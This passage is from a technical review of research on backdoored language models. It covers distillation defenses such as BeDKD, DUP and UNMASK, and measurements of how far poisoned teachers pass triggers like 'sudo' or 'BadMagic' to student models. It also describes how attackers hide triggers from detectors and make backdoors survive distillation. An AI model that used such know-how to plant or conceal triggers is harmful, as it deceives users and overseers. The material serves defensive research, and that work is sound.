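| Subordinate clause | 42.12 | 94.60 | 40.54 | 2.48 |
| Poetic style | 50.23 | 69.60 | 49.78 | 4.86 |
| Continuation written by GPT-2 | 6.08 | 95.72 | 65.77 | 0.23 |
| Rewording by GPT-3.5 | 29.28 | 97.52 | 68.69 | 3.15 |
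| Average | 21.3 | 92.91 | 43.28 | 1.79 |

Finding poisoned samples more than halved the average ASR, and repulsion removed most of what remained. BeDKD worked even against the style trigger, where the search missed half the samples, so what the student learned from 32 examples generalized to triggered texts it had never seen. The middle treatment is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't explain how plain distillation used the samples the search found. Adding the search to ordinary fine-tuning gave a lower average ASR, 24.36%, which again suggests that imitating a poisoned teacher helps the backdoor survive.

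The results were similar on OLID and AG's News. These are averages over the six triggers.

| Data | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.95% | 1.79% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| OLID | 97.81% | 1.27% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| AG's News | 99.19% | 0.81% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

The apparent gain in accuracy on SST-2 comes from one attack. Poisoning with GPT-3.5 rewordings had reduced clean accuracy to 83.14%, and BeDKD raised it to 90.25%. BeDKD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the other five attacks. It also lowered the accuracy of models that had no backdoor by 0.9 to 1.4 points, a modest loss for a defender who only suspects poisoning.

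The ratio of clean to poisoned samples affects both ASR and clean accuracy. With 80 clean samples per class instead of 320, the average ASR on SST-2 was 0.9%, but clean accuracy was only 87.6%. With 640 per class, clean accuracy was 90.7%, but the average ASR rose to 3.4%, including 10.09% for the style trigger. The number of poisoned samples stayed at 32, so adding clean data increased imitation relative to repulsion.

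BeDKD also worked on OLID when the clean samples came from outside that data set. The average ASR was 1.02% with texts from a separate hate-speech collection and 1.54% with texts written by GPT-4o. When the share of poisoned training samples in OLID was reduced to 5%, the average ASR was 1.28%. The method also kept the ASR below 5% on BERT-large and RoBERTa. These are all fairly small classifiers, so the experiments don't show whether 32 samples would be enough for a large model that generates text.

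### How DUP detects triggered inputs

DUP, Hu and colleagues' method, flags inputs to the deployed model that produce unusual hidden states. The defender needs a small clean dataset to establish which hidden states are normal, but doesn't need the poisoned training set.

The first part of the detector measures distance. It chooses the three layers that best separate the classes of clean text and computes, for each layer,

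M(x) = √((h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c))

where h is the layer's representation of the input, c is the average for clean inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where clean inputs vary little. The method averages it over the three layers.

The second part measures how the representation changes from each layer to the next. Its score is the largest singular value of a matrix of these changes, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the singular values are 6, 2 and 2, for example, the score is 0.6. A high score means that the changes mostly follow one direction, which Hu and colleagues treat as a sign of a trigger.

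The detector puts the two scores on a common scale and combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean validation inputs exceed it. The second score usually made little difference, but for a rare-word trigger in BART, an encoder-decoder text model, it raised the chance that a triggered input would score higher than a clean one from 85.71% to 99.27%.

On SST-2, the detector missed an average of 10% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged about 7% of clean ones. An appendix swaps the definitions of these two error rates, but only the definitions used here fit a threshold set on clean inputs. For BERT, the detector caught every input with the rare-word or sentence trigger but missed 32% of those with the style trigger and 44% of those with the subordinate-clause trigger.

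### DUP's training and its results

After detection, a frozen copy of the poisoned model serves as the teacher. The student is another copy with added LoRA matrices, and it minimises

L = −λ₁ KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ₂ L_label

The KL divergence is computed over the flagged inputs, and the minus sign means that training increases it. L_label is the cross-entropy on clean inputs with their true labels. Unlike BeDKD, DUP doesn't use the teacher to preserve ordinary behaviour.

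Hu and colleagues tested four triggers on SST-2: a rare word, a fixed sentence, the style of the Bible, and the subordinate-clause template. The table shows the average of their results.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 3.3% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| BART | 99.1% | 2.6% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8% | 0.5% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
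| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.0% | 0.1% | 94.8% | 86.5% |

The backdoors almost disappeared, but the larger models lost more accuracy. Repairing Qwen lowered its accuracy from 95.66% to 83.53% after the sentence attack, from 93.85% to 83.96% after the syntactic attack and from 95.28% to 87.26% after the style attack. Hu and colleagues describe DUP as preserving performance, which is much more accurate for BERT and BART than for Qwen. The repaired Qwen was on average less accurate than the repaired BERT, although it is more than 20 times as large.

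False alarms could have caused some of the damage, because the loss pushes the student away from correct answers on clean inputs that the detector flags. But they don't explain why Qwen suffered most, since the detector wrongly flagged slightly more clean inputs on Llama. A poor balance between λ₁ and λ₂ could also have contributed. Hu and colleagues varied these weights from 1 to 5 and found fairly stable results, but only on BERT.

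They also removed each loss term in turn, again on BERT. Without the label loss, the ASR fell to zero but clean accuracy collapsed. Without the KL term, clean accuracy stayed high and the ASR barely changed. The second result is consistent with the failure of ordinary LoRA training in most of the W2SDefense experiments.

An attacker who expects DUP could try to hide triggered inputs from the detector. Hu and colleagues simulated this by penalizing the distance between the hidden states of poisoned samples and those of clean samples from the target class during poisoning. With this penalty, the ASR after DUP rose from 1.64% to 3.51% for the rare word, from 5.81% to 12.28% for the style trigger and from 5.48% to 8.44% for the syntactic trigger. For the sentence trigger, it fell from 0.22% to zero. DUP therefore still worked against this attack, although the ASR for the style trigger doubled.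 They didn't test an attacker who designs the backdoor to resist the unlearning step.

It is also unclear how much triggered text DUP needs. Hu and colleagues don't report how many flagged inputs they trained on or whether they measured the ASR on different ones. This matters because a defender may see only a few triggered inputs before having to act.

### Why increasing a divergence needs a counterweight

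Ordinary distillation has a natural end point, because the loss is zero when the student matches the teacher. Repulsion has no such end point at the correct answer. Suppose the poisoned film classifier gives a triggered positive review a probability of 0.993 for "negative", and a clean model would give it 0.047. The divergence that DUP increases, KL(student ‖ teacher), takes these values:

| Student's probability of "negative" | Divergence from the teacher |
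|---|---|
| 0.993 (same as the teacher) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 |
| 0.047 (same as a clean model) | 4.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 |

The loss rewards the student for going past the clean answer. In DUP, the teacher's smallest probability sets an upper limit on the divergence for each input. BeDKD puts the teacher's probabilities first in its comparison, so its loss can grow without limit as the student's probability approaches zero.

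The logistic classifier with one trigger weight shows how repulsion can damage ordinary behaviour. The triggered review has a logit of −3 + 8 = 5, where the 8 is the weight v on "cf". Repulsion lowers v and the constant b by equal amounts, because both are added in full to this review's logit. If we ignore changes in the word weights, bringing the logit down to −3 lowers v and b by 4 each. A clearly negative review without "cf" then falls from a logit of 3 to −1, so the classifier calls it positive. Training on clean reviews pushes b back up, and any further drop in the triggered review's logit then has to come from v.

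This counterweight protects clean reviews, but none of them contains "cf", so it can't stop repulsion from pushing v below zero. With v = −5, the original attack would no longer work, but the trigger would still control the answer. Adding "cf" to a clearly negative review would change its logit from 3 to −2, and the classifier would call it positive.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* calls this trigger shifting and derives it for methods that increase the cross-entropy on poisoned samples. The gradient of that loss is p − 1 for the target label's logit and p_k for the logit of any other label k. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the target's logit and raises all the others, whether or not they are correct.

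DUP's loss has a similar problem with more than two labels. Suppose the poisoned teacher gives a triggered sports article probabilities of 0.97 for "World", 0.02 for "Sports", 0.007 for "Business" and 0.003 for "Technology". A student that moves all its probability to "Sports" reaches a divergence of ln(1/0.02) = 3.91. Moving it all to "Technology" gives ln(1/0.003) = 5.81, so the loss favours a wrong answer over the right one. Hu and colleagues report unlearning results only for SST-2, which has two labels.

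Some of the reported results may reflect trigger shifting. After the sentence attack, DUP left Qwen with an ASR of 0.00%, although the model mislabelled 16.47% of clean reviews. The trigger may have begun to make the target label less likely, as it may have when W2SDefense reached 0% on Llama 3. BeDKD's ASR of 0.00% for rare words on OLID, where accuracy was 80.81%, may have the same explanation. Measuring accuracy on triggered texts from every class would show whether the trigger had shifted, but neither the DUP paper nor the BeDKD paper reports this.

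### UNMASK: a trained response to the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* introduces UNMASK, which gives the student a specific answer to learn on triggered inputs. Masked diffusion models start from a fully masked answer and can also predict a masked token anywhere in the prompt, which helps the defender find the trigger.

The search assumes that a trigger strongly affects the answer and has little connection with the words around it. To measure the first property, UNMASK masks one prompt token at a time and compares the predicted answers by KL divergence, averaging the five positions that change most. For the second property, it computes

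independence = m / (m + c)

where c is the model's probability for the token given the rest of the prompt and m is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. If c is 0.0001 and m is 0.001, independence is 0.91. A word that fits its context well, with c = 0.2 and the same m, scores only 0.005. UNMASK multiplies the two measures and takes the token with the highest product as the suspected trigger.

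Both measures are necessary. For one backdoor that inserted the attacker's content, influence alone detected only 5% of triggered prompts when 5% of clean prompts were falsely flagged, while the product of the two measures detected all of them. Across all 40 poisoned models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at the same false-alarm rate. It also located the trigger correctly in 94% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and attack.

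For removal, the defender inserts the suspected trigger into ordinary prompts. A frozen copy of the poisoned model sees only the version without the trigger, while the student sees both versions. The student minimises

L = Σⱼ KL(teacher(x)ⱼ ‖ student(x + trigger)ⱼ) + β Σⱼ KL(teacher(x)ⱼ ‖ student(x)ⱼ)

Here x is the prompt, j runs over the positions in the answer and β is 1. The first sum trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary answers. Both use the model's first predictions, made while the answer is still fully masked, so the defender doesn't have to generate complete answers during training. In the tests, 600 LoRA steps on 512 unlabelled prompts were enough.

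In the logistic classifier, this loss is smallest when v is zero. If v becomes negative, the student's answer to a triggered review falls below the teacher's answer to the clean version, and the gradient pushes v back up. Matching therefore avoids the overshoot that repulsion allows.

The tests covered two attacks. BadDLM uses the trigger "sudo" to produce four kinds of behaviour, including malicious code and compliance with harmful requests. The table gives the ASR before and after repair, then the average quality of answers to clean prompts, which another language model rated from 1 to 5.

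| BadDLM behaviour | LLaDA-8B: ASR | LLaDA-8B: quality | Dream-7B: ASR | Dream-7B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 100% → 0% | 2.84 → 2.76 | 97% → 0% | 3.44 → 3.49 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 89% → 5% | 3.88 → 4.14 | 87% → 4% | 3.46 → 3.39 |
| Changed attributes | 88% → 0% | 3.98 → 3.90 | 99% → 0% | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| Inserted content | 96% → 0% | 3.37 → 3.40 | 92% → 1% | 3.76 → 3.38 |

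The second attack, ShadowMask, used eight pairs of triggers and target outputs on each of four models: LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B, MMaDA-8B and LLaDA2.0-mini. The average ASR on each model fell from at least 96% to 0%, and average quality changed by no more than 0.12 points. Across both attacks, the ASR fell from 95% to 1%. These attacks made the models do much more than choose a label, although the targets were still fairly specific outputs that a judge could recognise.

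The method depends on the poisoned model behaving well without its trigger. The false trigger rate was zero for most of the backdoors, but the LLaDA model trained to comply with harmful requests did so 18% of the time without its trigger, "sudo". The paper attributes this to the model's weak refusals. Distillation can't be expected to fix such behaviour, because it trains the model to match the teacher's untriggered answers.

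Researchers have applied the same idea to other kinds of model. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) trains a poisoned image generator to respond to a triggered prompt with the image it would produce for the clean prompt. In *TMT* (2026), a frozen robot-control model supplies its actions for a normal scene, and the student learns to take the same actions when the trigger is visible.

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning*, the triggered and clean answers both come from the model in training. The method also needs a separate loss on true labels, because a model that gave the same useless answer to every input would make the two answers match perfectly. The paper also bounds the trigger's remaining effect. If the KL divergence between the two answers is at most ε, adding the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most √(ε/2), which is ten percentage points for ε = 0.02. The bound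 covers only inputs and triggers for which the divergence is that small, so it can't rule out a second, unknown trigger.

### What happens when the search fails

The methods look for different things in different places:

| | BeDKD | DUP | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must find | 32 poisoned samples | Triggered inputs | The trigger itself |
| Where it looks | The poisoned training set | Inputs during use | Prompts during use |
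| Clean data for repair | 320 labelled samples per class | Labelled samples | 512 unlabelled prompts |
| Training on triggered inputs | Away from the teacher's answer | Away from the teacher's answer | Towards the teacher's answer without the trigger |

If BeDKD finds no poisoned samples, only the imitation half of its training remains, and plain distillation left an attack success rate of almost 93%. If DUP's detector finds none, the student trains only on clean labels, which Hu and colleagues found to leave the backdoor largely intact. Missing only some poisoned samples is less serious. Both methods removed most of the syntactic backdoor from BERT even though they had missed more than 40% of the poisoned samples.

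False alarms harm BeDKD and DUP in a different way, because repulsion then teaches the student to reject correct answers. DUP's threshold makes some false alarms inevitable. It would flag about 5% of clean inputs even on a model without a backdoor, and a defender who began unlearning without first checking for a backdoor would damage that model.

A wrong guess does less harm in UNMASK, because the student only learns to ignore a harmless word. But the real backdoor would probably remain, and the training loss could still fall to nearly zero, so the defender might think the repair had worked. To guard against this, the defender could insert the suspected trigger into many unrelated prompts before training. A real trigger should produce the same unusual behaviour in most of them, while an ordinary word that happened to matter in one prompt should not.

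Working from samples is an advantage when the trigger isn't a word. BeDKD and DUP can train on a sentence in biblical or poetic style without identifying what makes it a trigger. UNMASK searches for a token that it can insert elsewhere, and a style or grammatical structure has no such token. In tests with triggers of two or three words, UNMASK still detected between 61% and 100% of triggered prompts, but the paper doesn't report removing those backdoors. If the search returned only one word of a three-word phrase, the student might never train on an input that activates the backdoor.

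The attacker can also try to make the trigger harder to find. Using a common word as the trigger didn't help in tests of code-injection backdoors. UNMASK detected every prompt containing the trigger when it was "please", "given" or "function", even though "given" appears in 23% of ordinary coding instructions. In another test, the attacker trained the model with a penalty on how much the trigger changed its first predictions. This weakened the signal that UNMASK measures, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6% before any repair.

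## Measurements of what a new student inherits from a backdoored language model

A new student starts without the backdoor, so the defense works if the poisoned teacher doesn't pass it on. Since October 2025, several groups have measured how often teachers pass backdoors on. In most tests, students trained on the teacher's text, with no triggers in the data, inherited almost none of the backdoor. Students trained to match the teacher's token probabilities sometimes inherited more, and in some experiments a few dozen prompts containing the trigger were enough to transfer most of a backdoor.

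### Six poisoned Llama 2 models

De Muri and colleagues ran the basic test with six poisoned versions of Llama 2, each built to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They used each one as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B, which they trained by logit distillation on the teacher's answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca. They then tested with 300 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if the judge rated it above four out of five. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

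| Trigger | Teacher without trigger | Teacher with trigger | Student without trigger | Student with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| All three of these together | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
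| "SUDO" | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

For the trigger "Current year: 2024", the attack success rate fell from 21.0% in the teacher to 5.7% in the student. The student also complied with 3.7% of the requests without the date, so the trigger added two percentage points, or about six requests in 300. The largest difference for any student was three points, and differences this small could be due to chance.

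De Muri and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the rarity of the triggers in Alpaca, but the target behaviour probably matters too. Alpaca consists mostly of harmless instructions, which these teachers answer normally with or without the trigger. The student would therefore learn little about the backdoor even from an instruction that happens to mention "2024".

The result is less reassuring because most of the teachers had weak backdoors. Five of the six complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, and in one of them the trigger added just five percentage points, so there was little for the student to inherit. Only the "SUDO" teacher had a strong backdoor, and its student's ASR of 2.0% is the best evidence in the table that a student can avoid inheriting one.

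The student's safety training also worked against the planted behaviour. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat to refuse harmful requests, and distillation on everyday instructions provided little training against refusal. The "SUDO" teacher complied with harmful requests fairly often even without its trigger, but its student complied with only 1.3% of them under the same condition. The student therefore inherited neither the backdoor nor the teacher's general tendency to comply.

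Backdoors designed to survive distillation can reach an ASR of about 60% in students. The target behaviour mattered here too. When one Llama 2 model was distilled into another, the student's ASR was 25.3% when the target was harmful compliance and 62.8% when it was answering in French. The teachers' ASRs were 96.3% and 89.8%, so the harmful backdoor was slightly stronger before distillation. The two teachers had different training data, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the result fits the idea that safety training resists some backdoors more than others.

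### A strong backdoor with a harmless target

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) avoided both problems. They trained teachers from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families to refuse any request containing the string "tq". Safety training doesn't oppose refusing, and the teachers gave the planted refusal to at least 96% of triggered requests. The students, smaller models from the same families with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, were trained on the teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts and on its token probabilities.

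When none of the 3,000 prompts contained "tq", the backdoor didn't transfer. The students gave the planted refusal about as often with "tq" as with unrelated strings such as "zx" and "qv", and the difference was at most 0.4 points in every family. The one-weight example predicts this for a clean student that never trains on a triggered input.

However, the absence of transfer in the "tq" experiment is less certain than it looks, because Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact words of the planted one. A student that has never read those words may well refuse in others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), searching for the exact sentence gave an ASR of 0.0% for every student, while a language model acting as judge found refusal rates of up to 85.5%. Some of these refusals were stock apologies. Others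 gave the trigger as the reason, for example that "BadMagic" isn't a valid keyword in the database language SQL.

### Number sequences that carried benchmark knowledge but not a backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues compared two things a teacher might pass on by accident: its knowledge of a benchmark and a refusal backdoor. They distilled each teacher, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, into a clean copy of its original model and into a smaller model from the same family.

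The students trained on one of two data sets, each with 3,000 examples. In the first, the teacher continued lists of numbers such as "762, 352, 147, 287". In the second, it answered questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. For each data set, one student trained on the teacher's text and another trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

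The students gained benchmark knowledge through the text of the number sequences. Their average score rose from 26.25% to 29.42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 72.74% to 75.09% on ARC-Challenge, which has easier ones.

The GPQA result is weak evidence. The test has 198 four-option questions, so guessing gives 25% on average, and the gain amounts to about six questions. A clean teacher also raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 for the teacher trained on the benchmark. The difference was clearer on ARC-Challenge, where the same student scored 56.31% after learning from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.44% after learning from a clean one. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed on that test, perhaps because they were already high.

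The refusal backdoor didn't transfer to students through the same kind of text. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students trained on their number sequences refused 2.1% on average, almost the same as the 2.2% before distillation. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a model's probabilities at many positions, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

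Matching probabilities gave quite different results. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that students refused, averaged over the four students. One trigger was several common words scattered through the request.

| Trigger | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
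| A five-digit number (average of two) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 22.6 |
| Several common words | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 |

The high rate for common words agrees with the theory, because a student can learn about the words separately. The result for "BadMagic" is more surprising. In one Gemma-4B student it reached 41.5%, although the student had trained on no backdoor examples. De Muri and colleagues found no transfer with the same trigger, and their students matched probabilities too. (Mansurov and colleagues mistakenly describe that experiment as distillation on text.)

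Several differences might explain the disagreement. The earlier "BadMagic" teacher had an ASR of only 23.3%, and its target was harmful compliance. Shared starting weights may also have helped the backdoor transfer. With Dolly probabilities, the students that started from the teacher's original weights refused an average of 41% of triggered requests across all triggers, while the smaller students refused 21%. But the difference in size may explain part of that gap.

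It is also unclear whether the students learned to recognise "BadMagic" in particular or just became more likely to refuse requests with an odd string in the middle. In the "tq" experiment, the Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at random positions also refused 51% of requests containing an unrelated string. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test unrelated strings, and they ran their clean-teacher comparison only for the benchmarks. Their results show that probabilities carry something that text does not, but it may be broader than the backdoor. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

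### A French backdoor that passed through numbers

Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence that a student can inherit the trigger along with the behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. This teacher then continued number sequences, and a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B learned to match its probabilities. The student's training data contained no names or French.

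The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. Their rate with female names was about a quarter of the teachers' 95.5%. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on. Including male names makes this a much stricter test than using triggered prompts alone. The subliminal-learning theorem doesn't guarantee such a selective result.

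Several features of the experiment made the backdoor more likely to transfer. Teacher and student shared a base model, and Dubiński and colleagues selected the data to carry as much of the teacher's influence as possible, which a defender would have no reason to do. They collected answers to 200,000 prompts, discarded those that the original model would have given anyway, and kept the half of the remainder that was most characteristic of the teacher, leaving about 90,000 sequences.

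Transfer also depended on which weights the student trained. The successful runs used LoRA only on the attention layers. When teacher and student used LoRA of the same size on the other layers as well, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. Even with the successful settings, the rate varied across the three runs, from 15.0% and 16.8% to 38.8%.

The backdoor also passed through text alone, but this took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million number sequences without the teacher's probabilities. At the end of training, it answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names, down from 17.0% two checkpoints earlier. It never answered in French on prompts with male names. The first French answers appeared after about 3.4 million training examples.

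| | Probabilities | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| French with female names | 23.5% | 8.5% at the end, 17.0% at the highest point |
| French with male names | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Runs | 3 | 1 |

The text student needed 50 times as many different sequences as the other students, but the difference in the amount of training was smaller because the other students went through their data 16 times, for about 1.4 million examples. The comparison isn't exact, since the text student had a different kind of teacher and different LoRA settings.

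The text result suggests that the refusal backdoor may have failed to pass through number sequences because there were too few of them. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 sequences, while Dubiński and colleagues used 1,500 times as many examples for their text student. The number-sequence experiment shows that a small amount of text doesn't transfer the backdoor, but it is weak evidence about what millions of examples would do.

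A student may be much safer if its base model differs from the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for the ability to count letters, but not for the backdoor. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model as the teacher from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a comparison student with an untrained teacher.

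### When some of the prompts contain the trigger

Training prompts may contain the trigger by chance or because an attacker put it there. Sumit and colleagues tested this by putting "tq" in 150 of their 3,000 prompts, either at a random position or at the end. The teacher answered these prompts with its planted refusal, so the student could learn from examples of the backdoor.

They also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human answers to the ordinary ones and the planted refusal for the triggered ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that received the planted refusal. The last column shows how many percentage points higher this rate was with "tq" than with other strings for the students without a teacher.

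| Family and position of "tq" | Teacher: "tq" | Teacher: other strings | Student: "tq" | Student: other strings | Difference without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 88.6 |
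| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 77.1 |

With "tq" at the end of the prompt, all the distilled students acquired the backdoor. But the Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well from the 150 examples without a teacher, so a high ASR in a student doesn't prove that the student inherited anything from its teacher. For these two families, checking the teacher would not have protected the student from an attacker who could write both the prompts and the answers.

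The teacher mattered more when "tq" appeared at random positions. The Gemma student then refused 79.2% of requests with "tq", 53.7 points more than with other strings. Without a teacher, the difference was 9.8 points. The Qwen student refused slightly more often with other strings than with "tq", so it had learned only to refuse odd-looking requests.

The position of the trigger in the student's data also determined where the backdoor worked. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger "tq" at the end of requests also refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle, depending on the run. Their students refused 10% to 14% of requests with "tq" in the middle, but at least 85% of those with "tq" at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

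Students learned much of the backdoor from text alone in this experiment. Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of requests ending in the trigger "tq". Students that also matched the teacher's probabilities refused 95%, and those without a teacher refused about 10%. The text-only and no-teacher students saw the same refusals on triggered prompts, so the difference between them must come from the answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns another model's answers more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity to learn the backdoor.

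The number of triggered prompts mattered too. With 60 out of 3,000, the Qwen students refused requests ending in "tq" barely more often than requests ending in other strings. With 150, the difference was 51 points, and increasing the number to 300 added little. Because the total was always 3,000, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of triggered prompts matters more.

### On-policy distillation

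*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation can pass a poisoned teacher's backdoor to the student, even though the student trains on its own text and never on the teacher's.

Fu and colleagues planted four backdoors, each triggered by an uncommon word. Depending on the backdoor, the word made the teacher comply with harmful requests, prefer owls to other animals, write like a pirate, or label positive film reviews "negative". They tested four teacher–student pairs. In one, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters taught a clean copy. In the others, Llama 3.2 3B taught a 1B model, Qwen2.5 7B taught a 1.5B model, and Qwen3 32B taught an 8B model. Each student trained once on about 10,000 prompts.

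The harmful backdoor transferred in all four pairs. Its ASR was between 31.7% and 71.7% with the trigger in 0.5% of the prompts (about 50), and as high as 89.2% with the trigger in 2%. The other three backdoors also transferred to every student at 2%, with an ASR above 90% in all four pairs for the false film labels and between 69% and 77% for the pirate style.

The next experiment compared four distillation methods on the harmful backdoor, using Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student. All the students started from the same weights and trained on the same number of examples, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts. The results are averages with standard deviations.

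| Method | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | 56.7 ± 10.4% | 6.7 ± 2.9% |
| Logit distillation on the teacher's text | 61.7 ± 7.6% | 8.3 ± 2.9% |
| The on-policy loss, but on the teacher's text | 53.3 ± 2.9% | 16.7 ± 12.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 ± 8.8% | 15.8 ± 13.8% |

The second and third methods both use a KL loss, but the third measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as on-policy distillation does. This change alone didn't strengthen the backdoor, so training on the student's own text seems to account for most of the on-policy result. Part of the higher ASR with on-policy distillation reflects general harmfulness, because the false trigger rate was also higher than with the first two methods. The difference between the two rates was still larger with on-policy distillation (73.3 points) than with any other method (at most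 53.3).

The backdoor still transferred when Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers before the teacher scored them, so transfer doesn't depend on the teacher rewarding harmful answers that the student occasionally writes. In another test, they replaced the teacher's predictions for the triggered and clean versions of a prompt with a blend of the two. The difference between the student's ASR and false trigger rate then fell almost to zero. The student evidently learned from how the trigger changed the teacher's token probabilities, even in harmless answers.

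This suggested a defence in which the defender rewords each prompt by replacing uncommon words with synonyms, then compares the teacher's predictions for the two versions. If the predictions differ too much, the student learns from those for the reworded prompt. The attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 15.0%. The method resembles UNMASK and probably shares its weakness against triggers that are grammatical structures or styles.

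In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that reliably refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The students trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus 10 to 100 triggered ones.

The backdoor transferred more easily when teacher and student had the same base model. In that case, adding 3% triggered prompts produced an attack success rate (ASR) of about 67% in a 3B student and 50% in a 7B student. With the same 3%, the ASR stayed near zero in students smaller than their teachers. With 10%, it was about 98% in a 1.5B student with a 3B teacher and 52% in a 3B student with a 7B teacher.

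Longer training could make up for having few triggered prompts. With ten triggered prompts, the 3B student of a 3B teacher had an ASR near zero after eight passes through the data and about 67% after sixteen, but the smaller students' ASR was still near zero after sixteen. With 30, the 1.5B student's ASR rose from near zero after eight passes to about 81% after sixteen. A test halfway through training could have missed a backdoor that later became strong.

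Tests without the trigger would also have been misleading. In the main experiments, the students complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests when there was no trigger. Students with the same base model as their teacher complied with fewer of these requests than they had before distillation, even though they had acquired the backdoor.

The backdoor transferred more slowly when the teacher gave less feedback. In most of the experiments, the teacher scored the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. When the teacher scored only the token that the student wrote, the 3B student's ASR with ten triggered prompts was still near zero after twelve passes, compared with more than 40% when the teacher scored 16 tokens. Limiting the size of each score slowed the transfer further in several cases, but Luo and colleagues found that neither change reliably prevented it.

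### Conditions and outcomes

Each row of the table describes one set of conditions. "Same base" means the teacher and student started from the same model. The outcome is the ASR unless the table gives another measure.

| Experiment | Base model | What the student learned from | Data | Trigger in the data | Outcome in the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Same family (Llama 2) | Logits | 52,000 instructions | About 1% or less | 0.7–5.7%, close to the false trigger rate |
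| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller, same family | Text and logits | 3,000 prompts | None | No more refusals with "tq" than with other strings |
| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller, same family | Text and logits | 3,000 prompts | 5% | 16–79% at random positions, 95–97% at the end |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same base, or smaller | Text | 3,000 number sequences or answers | None | 0–5.5%, about the same as before |
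| Mansurov and colleagues, "BadMagic" | Same base | Logits | 3,000 answers | None | 16.5% and 41.5% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, "BadMagic" | Smaller, same family | Logits | 3,000 answers | None | 11.0% and 17.0% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Same base | Logits | 90,000 number sequences | None | 23.5%, and 0.0% with male names |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Same base | Text | 4.5 million number sequences | None | 8.5% at the end, and 0.0% with male names |
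| Luo and colleagues | Same base | On-policy scores | 1,000 ordinary prompts | 3% | About 50% and 67% |
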